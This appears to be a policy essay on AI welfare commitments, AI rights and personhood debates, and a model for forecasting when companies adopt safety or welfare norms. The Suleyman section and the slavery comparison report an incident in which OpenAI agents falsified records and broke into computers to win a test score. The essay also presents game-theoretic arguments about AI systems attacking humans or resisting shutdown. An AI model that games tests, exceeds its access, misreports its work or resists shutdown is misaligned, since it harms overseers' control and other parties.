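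The ban on cruelty, in force since 12 November, is the only one of these measures that restricts customers. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lists it last among rules that mostly protect people, such as those against bullying and promoting suicide. The company may warn users who break these rules, or slow, suspend or end their access. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* reports that users may still write fiction on dark themes. Goa (2026), in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*, points out that Anthropic enforces the ban with the conversation-ending tool it already had, and has published no figures on how often models use that tool. Unlike a cage-free pledge, which requires a company to change the eggs it buys, the ban does not restrict Anthropic's own conduct.

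Other companies have made few comparable commitments. Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, wrote in August 2025 that "torturing AI is not OK", but that was an opinion rather than a commitment.

### What a costly measure would be

In 2025 Kyle Fish, who works on model welfare at Anthropic, put the chance that a current model was conscious at about 15 per cent. Goa reports that Claude Opus 4.6 later gave itself a 15 to 20 per cent chance. Anthropic has done very little compared with a manufacturer, which would withdraw a product it thought had a 15 per cent chance of hurting customers. But a conscious system need not be suffering, and if it were, nobody knows what would relieve it. Some of Anthropic's measures may be cheap because the company doesn't know what spending more would achieve.

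Some welfare commitments would cost developers real money. A company could let its models turn down profitable work as well as abusive chats, hold back a finished model until outside researchers had assessed its welfare, or set aside computing power for a model to use as it liked. The most expensive step would probably be to give up some of the methods developers use to make models safe.

Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that these methods would often be serious wrongs if the models had interests of their own. They imagine Emma, an emulation of a human brain that a company builds in 2080 from scans of thousands of volunteers. Her thoughts are fragmented at first, as in a dream or psychosis, and engineers adjust her by trial and error through the equivalent of millions of years of brain activity. Once she can think clearly, the safety rules take effect,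 and her makers confine her, watch her and change her goals. We would call this imprisonment and brainwashing if they did it to a person.

Bradley and Saad chose an emulation partly because nobody makes money from one yet, so readers have no incentive to discount Emma's interests. They then apply the same reasoning to the successors of today's language models and conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating and aligning such systems, and that developers should resolve these problems first. They don't think aligning such a system ethically is impossible.

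If they are right, demanding welfare commitments could conflict with safety commitments. Developers test whether a model is dangerous partly by staging situations in which it seems to have a chance to misbehave, and observing what it does. A developer that refused to deceive its models would lose one of its better ways of detecting dangerous ones. The public would then bear some of the added risk, and AI safety campaigners might oppose such commitments.

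### The economic case for AI rights

Some writers argue that AI systems need freedom more than kindness, and that people would profit from granting it. One is Matthew Barnett, who wrote *AI welfare vs. AI rights* (2025) shortly before founding Mechanize with two colleagues. Barnett thinks that people who worry about AI welfare have borrowed too much from animal campaigns, which can only ask people to protect animals. He argues that advanced AI systems will be able to plan, negotiate and go to court, so they will be better off, like human adults, if they can own things and choose their work. He describes their present legal position as functionally equivalent to slavery.

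Barnett also argues on practical grounds that AI systems have less reason to deceive people or seize power if they can get what they want through trade and the courts, and that each trade benefits both sides. In an earlier post, *Consider granting AIs freedom*, he concedes that the public would probably dislike the idea strongly, at least at first.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that AI systems have any welfare. They consider future systems that are as capable as people and have goals their owners don't share. Under present law, such a system is its owner's property. The owner has good reason to shut it down or reprogram it, and a system that can plan has good reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model this conflict as a prisoner's dilemma. In their illustrative payoffs below, the first number is the AI system's payoff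 and the second is humanity's.

| | Humans attack or exploit | Humans leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI doesn't attack, and has no rights | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |
| AI doesn't attack, and has protective rights | 1,500 / 3,500 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If an AI system has no rights, it and the people it deals with each do better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get a payoff of 1,000 each, when peace would have given each of them 3,000. A protective right, such as a right against deletion, improves the AI system's position a little. People still make it work for them, but it obeys because it now gets 1,500 by obeying and only 1,000 by attacking.

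This peace is fragile. It requires more than 4,000 to divide, because the AI system has to receive more than 1,000 and humans have to keep more than 3,000, or they would rather leave the system alone. If humans could gain only 3,999 from attacking a peaceful AI system, no protective right would prevent the conflict. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that an AI system would believe a promise to respect such rights. Humans give something up whenever they honour them, and people who expected AI to grow stronger would be tempted to strike first.

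Salib and Goldstein prefer to give AI systems the rights that companies already have to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. People might then supply an AI system with computing power in return for a cure for a cancer. No contract could rule out a war between humans and AI, because after a breach there might be nobody left to sue. But many small bargains could make future trade worth more to both sides than winning a war. Salib and Goldstein think this could work even if AI systems surpassed people at every task, because the systems might still gain by concentrating on what they did best and leaving some other work to humans.

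The model treats humanity as one player, which leaves out the main political difficulty. A developer now keeps everything its AI models earn, minus running costs. If the models could sell their own labour, the world might be richer and safer, but the developer would lose its most valuable property. British planters were in a similar position. Abolitionists told them that free labour was more productive, but this did not persuade them to free the people they enslaved, and Parliament had to pay them £20 million. Developers would likewise have a reason to ask for compensation if governments acted on the economic case for AI rights.

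Salib and Goldstein may also be too pessimistic about promises that put the promiser at a disadvantage. Britain kept its ban on the slave trade for sixty years while its rivals profited from it, because voters cared about the ban. However, unlike the captives Britain protected, powerful AI systems might threaten those who made the promise.

A commenter on Barnett's post objected that economic rights would shift attention from the most vulnerable systems to the most powerful. The commenter argued that computing will become so cheap that the world may fill with many kinds of digital minds, some no more able to run a business than a child or an animal. In the commenter's view, protecting these minds from torture matters more than letting the clever ones trade. Barnett replied that clever systems may also be very numerous, and that a system that owned the hardware it ran on could protect itself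 from abuse. That answer works only for systems able to own things. Salib and Goldstein's argument also fails to cover weak systems, since it gives people a reason to bargain only with systems that could hurt them. Their argument fits Anderson's claim that the powerful listen to those who can resist.

Another commenter questioned Barnett's belief that people exploit animals largely because animals can't negotiate. Americans enslaved people who could negotiate, but this ability did not protect them, because the law gave slave owners everything they could have gained by bargaining.

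### Suleyman's warning

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, thinks even the measures that take little effort are dangerous. In *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, Suleyman (2026) calls AI systems "internally hollow" and argues that companies must not train them to act as though they had feelings or rights. Most of the essay is about Anthropic. He published a copy of the company's constitution and marked the passages that worried him.

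He accuses Anthropic of circular reasoning because it trains Claude on a document that says Claude may be a moral patient, then treats Claude's expressed uncertainty about its own nature as a reason for concern. This is a sound objection to relying on Claude's estimate of its own consciousness, but it would apply equally to the denials of a model trained to deny having feelings.

Suleyman also argues that consciousness probably requires life, because it likely evolved to help organisms stay alive and keep their bodies stable, and a language model has no body. He admits that scientists haven't settled the question, yet he states flatly that AI systems do not feel or suffer, which is more than his evidence can support. Salib and Goldstein point out that some theories tie consciousness to how information flows through a mind, which a computer might reproduce, while others tie it to having a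 body or to quantum effects in brain cells.

Suleyman worries most about losing control. He describes the summer's attack on Hugging Face, in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, falsified their records and told one agent to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". He asks readers to imagine the same agents believing that humans had unjustly imprisoned them. This is alarming, but by his own account the agents did all of it without any grievance, to get a better score on a test. Believing that it had rights might give a system another motive to escape, or might lead it to complain through a legal channel instead, if one existed.

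Commercial interest can't fully explain the opposition to AI welfare. Microsoft sells AI products, so it has a commercial reason to deny that they can suffer, but Anthropic sells the same kind of product and takes the possibility seriously. According to Goa, Pope Leo XIV, who doesn't sell AI products, has also rejected the premise that AI could be conscious.

### Personhood and the off-switch

Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, oppose giving machines rights nearly as strongly as Suleyman does, but they are more open to the idea of conscious machines. Erik Hoel is a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. They distinguish two reasons for treating something as a legal person. People are natural persons because each is a single conscious subject who lasts through time and can be happy or in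 pain, while companies are juristic persons because it is convenient to let them own property and sign contracts.

Hoel and Aguirre think that today's AI systems are unlikely to be conscious, given how engineers build them. Even if they were, a swarm of cooperating copies would not have the single lasting point of view that natural personhood requires. On juristic personhood, they fear that granting any rights would put humanity on a slippery slope. Companies have gained many person-like rights over the centuries, including the right to spend money on elections, and an AI system that ran a company would in effect acquire them all. Delaware is already exploring a kind of company that an AI agent would run by itself. In *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* (2026), Hoel adds that AI systems can be copied, so if they ever got the vote they would soon outnumber human voters.

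The history of companies is evidence for such a slope, but companies still can't vote after several centuries, so the slope can stop short of full political rights. Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too* distinguishes the "thin" personhood that companies have from the "thick" personhood of citizens, which includes political rights. It notes that UFAIR, a group that campaigns for AI systems, is asking for the thick kind. Salib and Goldstein want only the thin kind.

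Hoel and Aguirre recommend that developers build "qualiaphobic" networks, designed to have as little capacity for consciousness as possible. If such a network worked as well as an ordinary one, companies could avoid the moral problem by using it as a cheap substitute for a system that might suffer, much as refrigerator makers replaced CFCs. But no instrument can confirm that a network feels nothing, whereas chemists could measure whether a gas destroyed ozone.

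Several well-known figures, including Suleyman and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, have argued that rights for AI would make it harder to switch off a dangerous system. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) reply that American law routinely restricts the rights of persons, as long as officials follow a fair procedure. They conclude that even an AI system with a person's right to exist could lawfully have a compulsory off-switch, because switching it off need not destroy it. Its owner could save its weights and current state and restart it after a safety review. The law might object to permanent deletion, but they think suspension would be enough in almost every dangerous situation.

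They do not want rights for present systems, and they call their proposal a plan B in case a ban on building more advanced ones fails. They also suggest that a system with rights might be easier to switch off than one without, just as detaining a cooperative suspect is easier than clearing a minefield. American courts already let officials seize spoiled food in an emergency and hold the hearing afterwards, so requiring a hearing might not delay action against a system that thinks faster than people do.

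The harder problem is getting the system switched on again. Suspension could easily become permanent, because a suspended system can't complain, its owner may have a newer model to sell, and no official would want to be responsible if the reactivated system turned out to be dangerous. Anthropic's promise to keep its old models' weights gives them roughly the first half of this proposal, which is storage, but not the right to a review.

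### Companies and state legislatures

Other critics worry more about companies using AI systems to avoid blame than about the systems gaining power. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Stanger and Schneier, 2026) describes how Character.AI, which makes chatbot companions, defended itself when a mother sued over the suicide of her fourteen-year-old son. The company argued that users had a free-speech right to receive the chatbot's words, and that the chatbot was a service, so the law on defective products did not apply. In May 2025 the judge declined to accept either argument. OpenAI has since pleaded free speech in a similar case. *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale, 2024) had called robot rights a smoke screen that could shield companies from accountability.

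Although none of these companies claimed that a chatbot was a person, the cases show how a developer could gain from a right that it exercised through its product. The Constitution of 1787 similarly gave American slaveholders more seats in Congress by counting three-fifths of the enslaved population, who could not vote. If an AI system could fund election campaigns while its developer controlled its goals, the developer would have the extra influence.

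State legislatures have mostly acted to rule out AI personhood. Idaho passed the first such law in 2022, according to the California Law Review article *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, and Utah followed in 2024. The Idaho law also denies personhood to animals, the environment and inanimate objects, and Utah's adds plants and the weather. Supporters in both states thought that extending personhood beyond humans would dilute human rights. Hoel and Aguirre count at least four states with bans by 2026. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further by declaring AI systems nonsentient and barring them from marrying or owning property.

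Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, interprets the first two laws as a backlash against movements for animals, nature and AI, and expects more such laws. Idaho's took effect about five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it is very unlikely to have been a response to sympathy for chatbots. The list of entities it denies personhood suggests that campaigns to give rights to rivers and animals were the more immediate target.

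Supporting these bans requires no sacrifice today, and a later legislature could repeal them. They also allow the kind of protection Anthropic has adopted, just as Idaho makes it a crime to torture a cow even though a cow is not a legal person. But the bans block the economic programme of Barnett, Salib and Goldstein, because a system that is not a legal person can't sign a contract. The Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (2026) nevertheless expects politicians eventually to recognise some form of AI personhood, by analogy with companies.

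### Public belief and Licon's argument

In a 2023 national survey by Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues, one in five American adults believed that some AI systems were already sentient, meaning able to feel. Thirty-eight per cent supported legal rights for sentient AI, and 69 per cent supported a ban on creating it. Bradley and Saad note that younger people in this research were more concerned about suffering in language models. Noemi Dreksler and colleagues asked 838 American adults and 582 AI researchers how likely it was that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by 2034. The median answers were 30 per cent for the public and 25 per cent for the researchers. More people favoured than opposed protecting such systems, but support for protecting them was far weaker than support for protecting animals or the environment.

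These surveys came before Anthropic's ban and were about systems that most respondents thought did not exist yet, so the answers could change a good deal. The most popular policy in them is to avoid making sentient AI. That would protect both people and any potential victims, but it would also give developers a strong reason to insist that their systems feel nothing.

Better science may not settle whether AI systems are conscious. Naaman and Pasquale (2026) argue in *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness* that a test can measure what an AI system does, but someone still has to decide whether the result amounts to consciousness. They regard the dispute as a proxy for a larger one over whether to give AI moral and legal protection.

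Jimmy Alfonso Licon, a philosopher at Arizona State University, explains how politics is likely to handle such a question in *The Public Choice Problem of AI Rights* (Mises Wire, June 2026). Public choice theory studies politics on the assumption that voters and officials respond to incentives. Licon starts with two mistakes people might make: treating a system that can suffer as mere property, or giving legal protection and public money to one that feels nothing. People can't tell which mistake they are making because they can't observe whether a system suffers.

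A single vote almost never decides an election, so a voter loses nothing by being wrong about AI but may lose a lot by disagreeing with friends and allies. Licon infers that people will choose beliefs that show their loyalty. Extreme beliefs do this better than moderate ones, which anyone who followed the evidence might hold. Writers then supply each side with respectable arguments. On most disputed facts, such as whether a vaccine works, evidence can eventually prove one side wrong, but on AI consciousness it may never do so. Developers and advocacy groups stand to gain a lot from favourable rules, while the burden is spread thinly over taxpayers and people whose own needs might go unmet.

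The argument is slightly too broad, because nobody can observe an animal's suffering directly either. Yet in 2019 both houses of Congress passed, without recorded opposition, a federal ban on torturing animals. Licon could fairly answer that we share our biology with animals, which gives us a better basis for inferring that they feel pain, so AI is still the harder case. There is little sign so far that the parties have divided over AI consciousness. If they do, supporters of AI welfare will lose the chance to play one party off against the other, as the abolitionists did.

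Licon also mentions Eric Schwitzgebel's remedy, which is for developers to avoid systems of unclear moral status and build only obvious tools or beings that plainly deserve moral consideration. Licon doubts that any rule of this kind would survive lobbying, and thinks the moral status of a sufficiently sophisticated system would still be in question however its makers designed it.

In the Independent Review, Licon predicts that many voters will lobby to protect their relationships with AI, including romantic ones, whether or not AI has any moral standing. AI systems would then have a group of voters with a personal stake in them, which enslaved Africans lacked in Britain. But what these voters want may not be what is good for a system with interests of its own. For example, someone in love with a chatbot would object to giving it the right to leave as strongly as to its maker deleting it.

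### The comparison with slavery

Slaves and AI systems both make money for their owners, and neither can vote on how their owners treat them. Slave owners also warned that freedom would be dangerous, predicting massacres if Parliament freed the slaves, but emancipation day, 1 August 1834, passed peacefully almost everywhere. Their error is not a good reason to dismiss Suleyman's warning, because the slaves' wishes were much like anyone else's, while OpenAI's agents have already broken into other companies' computers in pursuit of a test score.

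The order in which Britain acted against slavery may be a better guide to what is politically possible. Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807, a generation before it made owners free the slaves they already had. A ban on building systems that might be conscious would resemble the first step, because it would leave existing property alone and require no decision about rights. But it could be very expensive if the most useful systems turned out to be the ones that might be conscious.

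Abolitionists could prove that the slave trade had victims, so its defenders had no good answer to the charge of cruelty. A company that wants to avoid costly protections for AI can answer that charge by saying that AI systems can't be hurt, which may be true.

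## How to forecast adoption

Each of the three views of abolition can explain almost any outcome after the fact, so a fair test needs forecasts written down in advance. A useful starting point is what a company gains and loses by making a commitment.

### A rule for adoption

Suppose that a company adopts a commitment when its private benefit plus the penalty it avoids is at least the direct cost plus the business it would lose to rivals who have not adopted:

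b + p ≥ c + L(1 − a)

Here b is the private benefit, such as fewer accidents or easier recruitment, and p is the penalty for refusing, including fines, lawsuits and a worse reputation. The direct cost, c, is the money and time the commitment takes. L is the business the company would lose by adopting the commitment if none of its rivals had, and a is the share of rivals that have.

Research on AI competition has mostly concerned the risk of losing ground to rivals. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) treats this risk as an obstacle even to letting outsiders check a laboratory's safety claims. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes an earlier race model by Armstrong and others, in which each developer chooses how safe to be and receives a score equal to its capability minus its safety. Cutting safety raises a developer's chance of winning,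 but also gives its rivals a reason to cut theirs.

Suppose the benefit is 1, the penalty 2, the cost 2, and the loss to rivals 5 times the share of rivals that have not adopted. If no rival has adopted, the benefit and penalty total 3 while the cost and loss total 7, so the company refuses. If 80 per cent have adopted, the loss falls to 1, both totals are 3, and the company breaks even by adopting.

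| Illustrative case | Benefit | Penalty | Cost | Share of rivals that must adopt first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 2 | 2 | 80% |
| Penalty rises by 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 40% |
| Cost falls by 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 40% |

A legislature that raised the fine for noncompliance and an engineer who made compliance cheaper would have the same effect on adoption, so someone who knew only that companies had adopted a norm could not tell which was responsible.

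At the starting values, nobody gains by adopting first or by leaving once everyone has adopted. Public agreement among chief executives is therefore weaker evidence of future adoption than it sounds. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that when Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind agreed within a day. Each of them could sincerely want a general slowdown and still refuse to slow down first.

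The rule simplifies competition by counting all rivals equally, though one strong company that refuses might take most of the business. It also assumes that the last company to refuse gains nothing from the others' restraint. If that company could win their customers, the gain it gives up by joining should count as part of its cost. Adding 2 to the cost at the starting point makes the comparison 3 against 4 even when every rival has adopted, so an agreement would fail without a larger penalty.

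The kind of penalty also matters. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models developers who may promise each other to act safely and who risk punishment only if they break that promise. This penalty encourages developers to keep their promises but may discourage them from making any, because a developer who never promised can take risks without being punished. California's law partly avoids this problem by requiring every large developer to publish a safety framework, though the framework can be lenient.

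### Telling pressure from cheapness

On the economic view, companies adopt a commitment after its cost or the loss to rivals falls. On the political view, they adopt it after the penalty jumps, which happens when officials need something from the people demanding the commitment. Moral campaigns can also work through the rule, by making customers and recruits care. But the rule has no term for conviction, so the best evidence for the moral view would be a company that keeps a commitment when the rule predicts it won't.

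Timing can mislead forecasters who use it to separate these explanations. Suppose that 35 per cent of companies have adopted for reasons of their own and the rest are waiting for the share of adopters to reach a threshold. A new law raises the penalty by 2 points, which lowers the threshold from 80 to 40 per cent, but no more companies adopt. A year later the cost falls by a quarter of a point, the threshold drops to 35 per cent, and the remaining companies adopt. An observer would credit the fall in cost, though the law lowered the threshold eight times as much. Forecasters should therefore record every change in cost and penalty when it happens, including those that seem to have no effect.

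Which company adopts first is also evidence. On the economic view, it should be the one with the lowest compliance costs or the least to fear from rivals. On the political view, it should be the one most exposed to the government, perhaps because it sells to the state or has just had an accident. On the moral view, it should be the one whose leaders or staff had already argued for the commitment, even if its costs are as high as anyone's. A market leader that moves first is hard to interpret, because a delay may hurt it less and because Amodei believes a company sets an example more effectively when it is ahead. Adoption by a company that is behind would be more informative.

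A norm that rests on conviction or pressure will survive a higher cost than one that rests on cheapness, but not necessarily a larger increase in cost. Suppose every company complies in two industries, one because the penalty rose to 4 and the other because the cost fell to 0. If the cost then rises by 2 in each, both norms survive. If it reaches 4 in each, companies in the first industry still comply because they weigh 5 against that cost, while those in the second weigh only 3 against it and stop. But the first norm would fail at a cost of 4 if the penalty went back to 2. Forecasters should look for cases where a cheap method disappeared and cases where the pressure eased.

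Forecasting adoption requires a way to tell whether a company has adopted a norm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds that companies have set their danger limits ad hoc, with little justification, and often test models against them using methods that outsiders can't check. A company could nominally keep its promise while interpreting it more and more loosely. A good forecast is about something outsiders can see, such as a release date or whether an inspector has access to the building.

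### Safety commitments under the rule

Developers face the dangers they create, so safety commitments bring them some private benefit even without a law. Commitments differ most in how much they disadvantage a developer against its rivals. Amodei's proposals of September 2026 roughly sort commitments by this disadvantage. He wanted each company to admit "embedded evaluators", outside inspectors with roughly the access of an employee, and Anthropic committed to this unilaterally. He thought that common limits on the pace of progress would need coordination among companies in democratic countries, with help from their governments, and that a worldwide limit would need agreement with authoritarian states.

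The rule predicts that inspections, audits and published risk reports will spread from company to company, but that developers will delay models for long periods only under a law or an agreement. This forecast would be wrong if several leading developers each held back models for months without either, or if a developer kept refusing inspectors after most of its rivals had let them in at little expense.

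Short delays may cost less than companies suggest. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 per cent in early trading on the day Amodei announced the six-week delay and the 14-day wait. This is weak evidence, because it covers only one morning and the shares had been recovering from a fall the week before. But investors would probably have sold if they had expected rivals to take much of Anthropic's business.

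StanislavKrym quotes Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A long slowdown that bound only American developers could use up that lead within a year. The loss to rivals would then rise sharply, even if every American company had joined.

The best published forecast of government action comes from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports a survey of AI experts, superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) and members of the public, conducted between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 25 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, 50 per cent by 2030 and 75 per cent by 2034. The American government's action against Anthropic's models on 12 June, two days after the survey closed,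 did not count, because the company had already released them. The estimate of 25 per cent by 2028 now looks low, although one action that nearly qualified doesn't refute the forecast.

Experts on the panel who expected restrictions to come late argued that companies' voluntary restraint would take the place of government action. Companies might restrain themselves to avoid penalties, and they would then be responding to the government even if it never acted. Few laws and many voluntary commitments would therefore not show that political pressure was weak.

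The panel's answers also help estimate how soon a disaster might create a political opening. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050 and, if so, a 25 per cent chance that it would happen by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly 15 per cent by 2031, though medians from a group do not combine exactly. A forecast that relies on a catastrophe to bring about new laws is therefore unlikely to prove right in the next two years. Smaller scandals may be enough, since the Hugging Face hack changed what OpenAI did even though it killed nobody.

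The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future* asked foreign policy specialists in 2026 what they expected by 2035. They disagreed about most things, but almost all thought governments were failing to keep pace with AI.

### Welfare commitments under the rule

An expensive welfare commitment fails the rule for a different reason. Suppose it costs the company 2, brings a benefit of 1 in goodwill, and carries no penalty for refusing. The company would decline even if every rival adopted it, because the cost would still exceed the benefit. A safety commitment might also cost 2 and carry no penalty, but bring a benefit of 3 because it protects the company's own staff and property. With the same loss to rivals as before, it becomes worth adopting once 80 per cent have adopted it. These numbers are also illustrative, but they show why an agreement among companies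 could secure the safety commitment and not the welfare commitment.

Companies will probably keep adopting welfare measures that cost them almost nothing. They probably won't adopt expensive ones until a law requires it, the cost falls sharply, or their leaders are willing to lose money. This forecast would be wrong if a developer gave up a profitable product or an effective training method for the sake of its models.

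Companies may be able to lower the cost of protecting AI welfare by delaying payment. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggest that developers save copies of early AI systems so that society can compensate them later for restrictions that safety required. Developers could then keep the restrictions while they were needed, with less conflict between safety and welfare. If companies adopt norms more readily when they cost less, they should find this promise easy to make. It would be harder to keep, because payment would be due when the old systems were no longer useful to anyone.

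*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) provides the most detailed forecasts about AI welfare, based on a survey of 67 people in February and March 2025. Respondents included 18 researchers on digital minds (computer systems capable of subjective experience), 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 20 philosophers and other academics, and 7 professional forecasters. Their median estimate of the chance that digital minds will exist was 20 per cent by 2030, 40 per cent by 2040 and 50 per cent by 2050.

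Caviola and Saad then asked what the world would be like ten years after the first digital mind, assuming that it was a machine-learning system created by 2040. About 50 people answered these questions.

| Ten years after the first digital mind | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Citizens who believe that digital minds exist | 60% |
| Citizens who think they should have basic protection from harm | 50% |
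| Citizens who think they should also have civil rights | 30% |
| Chance that their rights are among the five most contentious issues in American politics | 37.5% |

The participants disagreed widely, especially about politics. Caviola and Saad warn that the sample probably has too many people who find digital minds likely or important. The differences between groups support this warning. The researchers on digital minds put the chance of a digital mind existing by 2040 at about 50 per cent, while the professional forecasters put it at 15 per cent, though there were only seven forecasters.

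These are forecasts of opinion, which companies might not follow. Several participants made a comparison with farm animals. Many people say these animals deserve better treatment but keep buying meat. One participant suggested that people who profit from AI systems might conclude that the systems feel nothing. If half of citizens favoured protection but none of them changed a vote or a purchase, the penalty in the rule would stay close to zero.

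The survey also asked about a ban on creating digital minds until 2040. Only 8 of the 65 participants who answered thought such a ban would be bad, leaving aside whether anyone could enforce it. The median participant was neutral or unsure about whether protecting people from AI and protecting digital minds would help or hinder each other, though the average answer leaned slightly towards help.

### Twenty years, forty-six years and 2027

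Britain abolished its slave trade 20 years after the abolitionists formed their first committee, and passed the law that ended slavery 46 years after. Amodei traces proposals to pause or slow AI back to 2023. If AI reform followed the same timetable from that year, the first major reform would come in 2043 and the second in 2069.

There may not be that much time. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published by the AI Futures Project in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as before, with perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration due to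 AI itself.

These forecasters have predicted both faster and slower progress than they later observed. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in their best-known scenario, a figure they later raised to 75. By November, they inferred an acceleration to which even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance. Their dates also change quickly. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that one author's median date for automating programming moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. Even a date ten years after 2027 would be reason to worry, because it would come before the British timetable had produced its first law.

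Abolition was unusually slow, though. Governments signed the ozone treaty two years after scientists reported the hole over Antarctica, and the landmine treaty five years after the campaign against landmines began. Most of the governments that signed these treaties expected to lose little, and they may expect to lose little from many AI safety rules too.

On the political view, the next American presidential election, in November 2028, may come too late. If the 2027 forecast is right, an opening would have to come instead from an accident, a scandal or a bargain in a closely divided Congress. The public may also think there is more time than there is. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey from the spring of 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour programming tasks reliably by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member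 of the public by 2037.

Moral argument could work faster than it did in Britain if it has to persuade only a few companies. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that competition puts each company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Many of them would be hard to replace. But *Pacing the Frontier* asks the American government to help develop ways to slow AI down, and does not commit its signers to leave a company that refuses to slow down.

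A slowdown could give persuasion more time, but the current proposals would add little. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait, the shortest Amodei wants in law, would postpone superintelligence by about four months, and that Anthropic's 14-day version would postpone it by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so their results don't independently confirm that group's estimates. Amodei hoped pacing might gain "an extra year or two", but Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years.

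Protection for AI welfare could arrive after most of the harm. Caviola and Saad's median participant expected that, within five years of the first digital mind, digital minds would together have as much capacity to be helped or harmed as a billion people. Half of citizens would favour protecting them only about five years after that, and a law might take longer. Most participants thought digital minds were unlikely to come before AI that matches people at almost all economically valuable work, and many based their dates on when they expected such AI. They would probably give earlier dates now, because the survey predates the recent acceleration in AI progress.

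### Indicators up to the end of 2028

A forecaster should start from how often companies keep comparable promises, using lists that include the broken ones, and then adjust that estimate as events like these occur.

| Event by the end of 2028 | View it would support |
|---|---|
| A leading developer delays another model by months, with no law, accident or fall in cost to explain it, while rivals release theirs | Moral argument |
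| Anthropic lengthens its 14-day wait towards 60 days before any law requires it | Moral argument |
| Anthropic shortens or drops the wait after a rival overtakes it | Economic change |
| Developers that had refused embedded evaluators admit them once insurers or large customers reward it | Economic change |
| Congress passes binding rules soon after a scandal, or when a narrow majority needs the votes of people worried about AI | Political openings |
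| The United States, Britain or the European Union blocks the first release of a model on safety grounds | Political openings |
| A second leading developer adopts a welfare measure that loses it substantial revenue, soon after a campaign demands one | Moral argument |
| A developer withdraws a welfare measure the first time it slows a product | Economic change |

Some of these events could happen together. If Congress passed a law after a scandal, and compliance had just become cheaper, the law would fit two views. To tell them apart, the forecaster would have to check whether companies had begun to comply before the law passed. If none of these events happens, the economic view gains the most support, because on that view companies avoid commitments for as long as they are costly.
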